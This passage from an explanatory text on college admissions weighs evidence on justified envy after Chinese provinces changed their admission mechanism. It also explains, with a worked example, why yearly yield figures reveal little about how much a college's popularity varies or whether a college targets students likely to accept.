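Kang and colleagues compared changes in provinces that switched with changes in those that had not. They used eight measures, including whether a student envied anyone, how many students she envied, and how large the differences in exam rank and university quality were. All eight fell after the switch. The improvement was smaller with six choices in the first band than with five, so it did not simply grow with the number of choices. Students in the middle of the score distribution had the most justified envy and gained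 the most from the change.

These measures assume that students prefer better-ranked universities, so they would count a student as envious even if she had turned one down to stay near home and had no complaint. This would bias the estimated effect only if such choices changed along with the mechanism. Ten provinces also began letting students apply after learning their scores in these years, which could itself reduce envy, so a fair comparison must separate the effect of this reform from that of the change in mechanism.

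In the Ningxia region, Kang and colleagues could also observe students whom no university admitted, so their evidence there doesn't depend on this assumption. After the reform, fewer students ended up without a place, and fewer spent another year at school to retake the exam.

### What yearly yields can show

The models of Che and Koh and of Dai and Jordan both assume that a college's popularity varies from year to year, so the chance that a student accepts its offer changes by more than individual students' decisions would explain. A college can look for such changes in its yearly yields.

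A small college's yield has to change more than a large college's for the change to be statistically significant. Suppose students decide independently and 40% accept. Chance alone would rarely change the yield between two years by more than about 2.5 percentage points at a college that makes 3,000 offers, or about 8 points at one that makes 300. A small college's popularity could therefore change considerably without a significant change in its yield.

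Three years of yields are also too few to measure how much a college's popularity varies. If yearly yields follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about half the three-year estimate to more than six times that estimate. A college deciding whether to pass over contested students needs to know whether their acceptance probability is likely to range from 0.45 to 0.55 or from 0.2 to 0.8, and it can't reliably determine this from three yields.

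Yields are even less informative about whether colleges already target. In the 60-seat example, a college that follows its ranking makes 140 offers. Sixty students accept in an unpopular year and 120 in a popular one, so its yield is 43% or 86%. A college that targets makes 60 offers to students who always accept. Its popularity varies just as much, but its yield is 100% every year because it avoids students whose decisions vary. A steady yield could therefore mean either that a college has no reason to target or that it targets successfully.

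A change in yield is also ambiguous, because it could reflect a change in popularity, in financial aid, or in the kind of student the college admits. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need many years of data on the college's own ratings of its applicants, its offers, and the students' replies. Targeting would then show up as a pattern of passing over highly rated applicants whose acceptance was hard to predict.

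More direct evidence of targeting comes from the Israeli psychology programmes before they adopted a clearinghouse. They made offers by telephone in three rounds, and applicants could hold an offer only until the last round. Hassidim and colleagues report that programmes offered more places than they intended to fill, as they would under Dai and Jordan's procedure. But early on they also approached applicants who were likely to accept, such as those whose families lived nearby.
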